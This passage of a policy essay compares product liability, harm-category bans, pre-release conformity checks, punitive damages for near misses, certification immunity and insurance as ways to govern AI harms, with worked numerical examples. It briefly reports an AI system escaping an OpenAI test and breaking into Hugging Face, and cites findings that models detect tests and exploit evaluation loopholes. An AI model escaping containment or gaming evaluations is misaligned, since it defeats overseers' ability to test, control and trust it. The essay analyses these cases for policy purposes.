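The starting dates are the weakest part of the table. Allmendinger and colleagues had no date for the start of the harm in 865 of their 1,901 matched incidents, so they used the date under which a database listed the event. The OECD monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events, so a new lawsuit can look like a new harm. For example, New Mexico's suit against xAI appeared as an incident dated 1 December 2026, although the Grok scandal was then nearly a year old.

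Finding an earlier case of a harm would lengthen its lag. The six harms are also well known because they attracted reporters, lawsuits or legislators, so they don't show how long the law takes to name an obscure harm. Counting to the first statute anywhere also makes lawmaking look faster. Virginia's law took 19 months but protected people in only one state, while Congress took nearly seven and a half years to make publishing sexual deepfakes a federal crime.

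The dates of the lawsuits also make liability rules look faster than they were, because families do not receive compensation when they file. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's makers 13 months before New York's law took effect, but the May 2025 ruling only allowed her case to continue, and the settlement came two months after the law took effect. New York's November date can similarly make the statute look faster than it was, since companies did not necessarily comply that month.

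## The arguments for each approach

The slowness of legislatures is an argument for product-liability rules only if those rules would work better, and scholars disagree about whether they would. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about when a government should regulate a danger in advance and when it should let injured people sue. Most positions on AI apply one side of that older argument.

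### Rules on uses

Wang and colleagues prefer rules on uses and consequences partly because such rules are hard to evade. In their example from farming, the European Union regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce similar traits. Those crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or riskier. AI developers would have a similar reason to work around a rule based on a technical feature of a model, such as its training compute. A rule that names the harm removes that reason because it applies whatever the technique.

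Supporters of harm-category rules also think that each harm needs its own experts. Copyright courts have spent decades working out when a copy is unlawful, and the officials who regulate dangerous pathogens are used to acting before the evidence is complete. A single authority for AI would have to learn all of this from scratch.

Another advantage of a ban is that a company can read it before acting. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer point out that courts make mistakes, particularly about complex risks, and that firms afraid of those mistakes do less or stay out of a market. Rules set in advance, with or without lawsuits, can therefore encourage useful activity. This is a good argument against relying on courts alone, but it supports a clear conformity rule as much as a clear ban, and not every ban is clear. Under Minnesota's ban on sexual deepfake tools, a company cannot be sure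 whether its tool may replace a man's trousers with running shorts.

The free-speech argument is mainly against strict liability, which applies without fault. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, quotes the law professor Leslie Kendrick, who describes the usual worry that strict liability for harmful speech would "overdeter, or chill, valuable speech". A company that had to pay for every harmful answer about suicide might block the subject, even for a nurse or a novelist. A criminal ban leaves more room for valuable speech if it punishes only people who act knowingly. But Minnesota's ban does not require knowledge, and American courts are strictest with laws that single out content.

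Rules on uses also apply only where there is a user, and no user was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. The exception that Wang and colleagues make for severe risks could cover some such cases.

A rule on uses can make the underlying AI model less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of two companies, one that develops a general-purpose AI model and one that adapts it for a particular market. The companies agree how to share the revenue, then invest in safety one after the other. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

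Requiring only one of the companies behind a product to meet a minimum safety level can make the product less safe. Suppose a model developer and a second company both add to the safety of a finished product. Each unit of safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which they share equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product reaches a safety of 2 and each company earns 3 (half of 8, minus a cost of 1). If the regulator requires only the second company to bring the product to 1.6, the developer can stop investing and earn 3.2, because the second company has to meet the requirement anyway. The second company then does all the work and earns 0.64, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

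If the regulator requires 1.5 from the developer and 3 from the finished product, each company adds 1.5 and earns 3.75. Both earn more than they did without regulation because neither can leave the work to the other.

This argument depends on customers paying for safety. If they don't, neither company invests in it without regulation, so a weak rule can't reduce their investment. The argument also assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum, which is optimistic. Still, it raises a reasonable concern about laws such as the EU's ban on sexual deepfake tools, which applies to finished systems but not to bare models.

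### Checks before release

The main argument for conformity rules is that only the developer can test a model thoroughly and fix it for everyone who builds on it. The European Parliament's text on foundation models is based on this argument.

Some harms are also too large or too diffuse to compensate. Tran sorts risks by their complexity and by how quickly someone must respond. If a chatbot falsely accuses a man of bribery, a court can put a figure on that one victim's loss. An AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure might hurt people in several countries and cost more than the company responsible owns. Slow damage to public debate has millions of victims, hardly any of whom could prove their loss in court. Lawsuits do little about these last two harms, so any protection has to come before they occur.

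The best reply is that testing before release has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a broader objection in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that regulators are good at making companies adopt precautions that already work, but nobody knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe, so no list of rules would be enough, short of banning models above some level of capability.

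That is a reason not to rely on conformity rules alone, but a poor reason to do without them, because some of the worst failures of 2026 did not involve unsolved scientific problems. OpenAI's staff knew of earlier escapes when they resumed the tests in July, and a rule requiring them to wait for an outside check would have needed no new research.

### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell worked out the standard comparison between regulation and lawsuits. In a working paper that he published in a journal the next year, Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that should decide between them:

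- whether the companies or the authority know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for the harm it did
- whether anyone would sue it
- what each system costs to run

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he put the first three into a mathematical model. A company can spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best if the company minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

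x + p(x) · h

A company that fears only lawsuits minimises a smaller sum:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Under liability rules, a company spends too little on care unless victims are certain to sue and it owns enough to pay for the harm in full. A regulator can require more care, but it does not know how dangerous each company is. It therefore has to require the same care from all of them, which is too much for the safest and too little for the most dangerous.

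In Shavell's numerical example, an accident costs between $10,000 and $100,000, and only the company knows how much. The best uniform standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. Lawsuits alone work better than that standard if companies own $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, or if companies own $70,000 and victims sue 65% of the time. The standard works better if companies own $60,000 and victims sue 50% of the time. In the first two cases, using both works best, with the standard lowered to $70 and $76 respectively, because the fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies spend more than the standard requires.

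The same arithmetic works for general-purpose models. Suppose a failure would do $10 billion of harm, and the chance of it over the model's lifetime is 2%. Extra tests costing $20 million would cut the chance to 1%. The tests prevent $100 million of expected harm, so somebody should run them. Whether a developer that fears only lawsuits would do so depends on its wealth and its victims:

| Developer | Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Expected damages the tests save | Does it pay for the tests? |
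|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $100 billion | 90% | $90 million | Yes |
| Large company, harm hard to trace | $100 billion | 10% | $10 million | No |
| Start-up | $1 billion | 90% | $9 million | No |

A regulator that knew about the flaw could order the tests in all three cases. If it knew only that one developer in ten had such a flaw, it would have to order all ten to run them, and they would spend $200 million to prevent $100 million of harm.

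The knowledge factor matters more when capabilities are unforeseen. A regulator does not know which test to order when nobody has described the flaw. If the large company in the first row only suspects a flaw and puts the chance that it exists at one in four, the tests would save it $22.5 million in expected damages. That is still more than they cost, so the threat of lawsuits gives the company a reason to run them. However, Shavell also considered risks that the authority understands better than the companies. An office that received incident reports from every developer could notice a pattern that no single company would see.

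The chance of a lawsuit varies widely between harms. A family can easily find out which chatbot a teenager was using, but a person who loses money to a cloned voice may never learn which software made it. Shavell notes that harm can also go without a lawsuit because it appears only years later or because the losses are spread so thinly that no single case is worth bringing.

Lawsuits are cheaper to administer because they cost nothing until somebody is hurt, while a regulator must check every company, including the careful ones. This advantage matters less for the largest models, which only a few companies make, than for the thousands of businesses that build on them.

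Shavell expected that combining the two approaches would usually be best, with modest standards and no immunity for companies that meet them. But if victims rarely sue or companies can pay little in damages, lawsuits add nothing once a good standard is in place.

### Damages for near misses

Weil accepts that developers could not pay for the worst harms, and tries to solve the problem within tort law. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could be compensated. He proposes strict liability, which American law already imposes on abnormally dangerous activities. His examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, where people must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Negligence law requires only established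 precautions, while strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent better ones.

His more original proposal is to add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, after a near miss. The developer could not pay for an actual catastrophe, so it would pay for the risk after a smaller accident. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial tricks 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. The $2 billion would be split among the victims, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

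Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, here $2 billion. C_P / C_T is this victim's share of all the ordinary damage, here one hundredth. The last fraction measures how closely her kind of injury is connected with the catastrophe. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve her expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and close to 0 if they barely affect that risk. E_A is the average of this measure across all the ordinary injuries. A victim whose injury is half as closely connected as the average would receive $10 million.

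American courts would resist punitive damages of the kind Weil describes. These normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could remove the malice or recklessness requirement, but the constitutional limit would be harder to remove.

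The scheme also depends on near misses, because it does not deter developers if dangerous systems cause no smaller accidents before a large one. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent a large one, so he gives great weight to the connection between the two. On the blog of the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that liability cannot hold a laboratory responsible when its progress pushes rivals into taking risks.

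The Hugging Face break-in looks like the near miss he has in mind, because the damage was modest but the behaviour was alarming. But a court can award punitive damages only on top of an ordinary claim, and Hugging Face may not have one.

Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who want tort law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives and who worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. He argues that strict liability stops only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That holds if the developer collects the benefits, but if most of them go to other people, a developer that bears all the risk may abandon a project worth doing. Weil would address this with subsidies and prizes. That works in theory, but it depends on the government paying for the right things.

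### Are the lawsuits worth their cost?

In a later paper, *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that the case for product liability is weak for widely sold goods such as cars and drugs. They accept that liability can make products safer, make prices reflect risks and compensate the injured. But companies with dangerous products already lose customers, regulators already set safety standards, and insurance already pays many hospital bills, so Polinsky and Shavell count only what lawsuits add. Researchers had studied several widely sold products and found no measurable gain in safety from liability. On average, each dollar that victims receive also costs more than a dollar in legal expenses.

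Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, called this evidence scant, consisting largely of anecdotes about falling sales and a few inconclusive studies. They pointed out that the argument would abolish even ordinary negligence claims against manufacturers, and doubted that any body of law could prove its worth by such a test. Above all, they thought a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable. Polinsky and Shavell had deliberately left such questions of fairness out of their analysis, as economists usually do. Goldberg and Zipursky admitted that product liability is expensive and that juries sometimes mishandle science, but saw these as reasons to reform it. Polinsky and Shavell defended their original view in a rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010).

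The sceptical argument about product liability is weaker for chatbots than for cars. When the first families sued over chatbots and self-harm, there was no regulator's standard they could rely on. Many people use chatbots for free, so they can't learn much about the risks from prices. Conversations are private, so a chatbot may behave dangerously for a long time before the company loses customers. Character.AI did restrict teenagers' use after families sued, although legislators and journalists were also putting pressure on it.

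Polinsky and Shavell also make an exception for strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill. The case for liability is stronger there because a polluter does not lose strangers' business by harming them. Hugging Face was a stranger to OpenAI's test, and so were many of the women whom Grok's users undressed in images. On the sceptics' reasoning, these victims should have stronger claims than a chatbot's paying customer, but American product law gives them weaker ones because their losses are mostly humiliation or money.

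The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* suggests that courts may judge the risks of new products more harshly than familiar risks. A chatbot that gave better medical advice than most websites but occasionally made a bizarre mistake might lose in court, while the websites continued to mislead people.

### Immunity in exchange for certification

Some proposals would protect developers from certain lawsuits in return for good conduct. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would have the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer and meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Ball thinks government agencies adapt too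 slowly. He also thinks regulation should target companies rather than models, because companies update their models almost weekly. His certifiers would therefore examine the whole company, including the systems it uses only internally.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead give developers immunity when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make mistakes using their models, provided the developers publish the models' specifications and known limits.

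Ball's bargain would protect developers in only some of the cases from 2025 and 2026. It would cover most of the Grok images, since users asked for them, so the women in those pictures would lose their tort claims against xAI if it were certified. It would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customer. Whether it covered the suicide cases would depend on how misuse is defined, because OpenAI has already argued that Adam Raine's conversations broke its terms.

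A defender of immunity for certified developers can argue that victims of misuse give up little, because courts rarely blame the maker of a general tool, and that they benefit from someone having inspected the developer. But immunity removes the reason to exceed the standard. In Shavell's example, the most dangerous companies exceeded it only because they feared lawsuits. To make up for that, a certifier would have to set a much stricter standard while competing for developers' business.

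### Judging foresight after the accident

Much of this disagreement is about whether a court can fairly decide, after an accident, what a company should have expected. Weil trusts juries more than regulators on this question because a jury knows how a particular system failed, whereas a regulator has to guess beforehand. But his formula for punitive damages requires jurors to put some of that knowledge aside. They may use the accident to decide which disaster scenarios to examine, but they must estimate the probabilities from what the developer knew, or should have known, at the time.

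People find it difficult to judge a past decision without being influenced by its outcome. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of those who judged beforehand thought the flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent not to take them, and a warning about hindsight made no significant difference. With AI, even honest experts may disagree beforehand. *Efficient Liability Law* points out that parties can reasonably hold different views of the probabilities when a technology is relatively untested.

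Harm-category rules avoid much of the problem of deciding what a developer could have foreseen, because the legislature identifies the harms in advance. The EU's ban on sexual deepfake tools brings back some of the problem because it depends partly on what was reasonably foreseeable. Strict liability avoids the problem when courts set compensation, but not when they set the punitive damages Weil proposes. Conformity rules can help courts here, because a risk assessment that the developer dated and filed before release is far better evidence of what it expected than its employees' memories three years later.

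### The cheapest precaution

The sides also disagree about who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Supporters of conformity rules and of strict liability generally think it is the developer. If a model gives wrong medicine doses, its developer might fix it for $20 million, while 1,000 app companies spending $50,000 each on a filter would spend $50 million in total. Wang and colleagues want regulators to look at the whole chain of events, since controlling the materials may be the best way to prevent a biological attack. Whether hiring software is fair depends heavily on how the employer uses it, which the developer cannot see.

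Both views can be right about different harms, so a law that always holds the same party liable will often pick the wrong one. Product liability is more flexible, because the victim can sue every company in the supply chain and leave them to divide the damages. Wang and colleagues doubt that dividing damages will go smoothly for AI. A court can usually distinguish a faulty brake from the rest of the car, but once a second company has retrained a model, nobody can separate that company's contribution from the original, and the parties will spend a great deal on experts who try.

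### What insurers will cover

Insurance matters to all sides. Polinsky and Shavell consider how much victims recover from it without suing. Weil would require developers to carry more of it as their models become more dangerous, a position repeated in Harvard College's (2026) announcement of his February talk. Under his proposal, a company could not release a system if it could neither persuade an insurer that the system was safe nor raise enough capital to cover itself.

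So far the ordinary losses look insurable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen to date, and Tran describes insurers piloting cover for chatbots' false answers. But many of those existing policies did not mention AI, and insurers have begun to change the wording. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted broader exclusions for some of its policies. We can't tell from these clauses how many insurers use them, and those that do may sell AI cover separately.

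Catastrophes are much harder to insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that larger losses are almost uninsurable. It also predicts that insurers will keep struggling to price criminal misuse, as they do with hacking.

Supporters of liability draw opposite conclusions from this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours strict but capped liability, borne by one party alone, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did something similar for nuclear power, capping operators' liability and requiring them to insure up to the cap. An insurer can price a capped risk. Weil rejects the cap because it would leave the public bearing the extreme risks that he most wants developers to think about. But California and some other states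 do not let companies insure against the punitive damages he proposes. A large developer might pay them out of its own funds, but a start-up could not, and if its policy also excluded generative AI, ordinary damages could ruin it too. It would then have little more reason to pay for extra tests than the start-up in the table.
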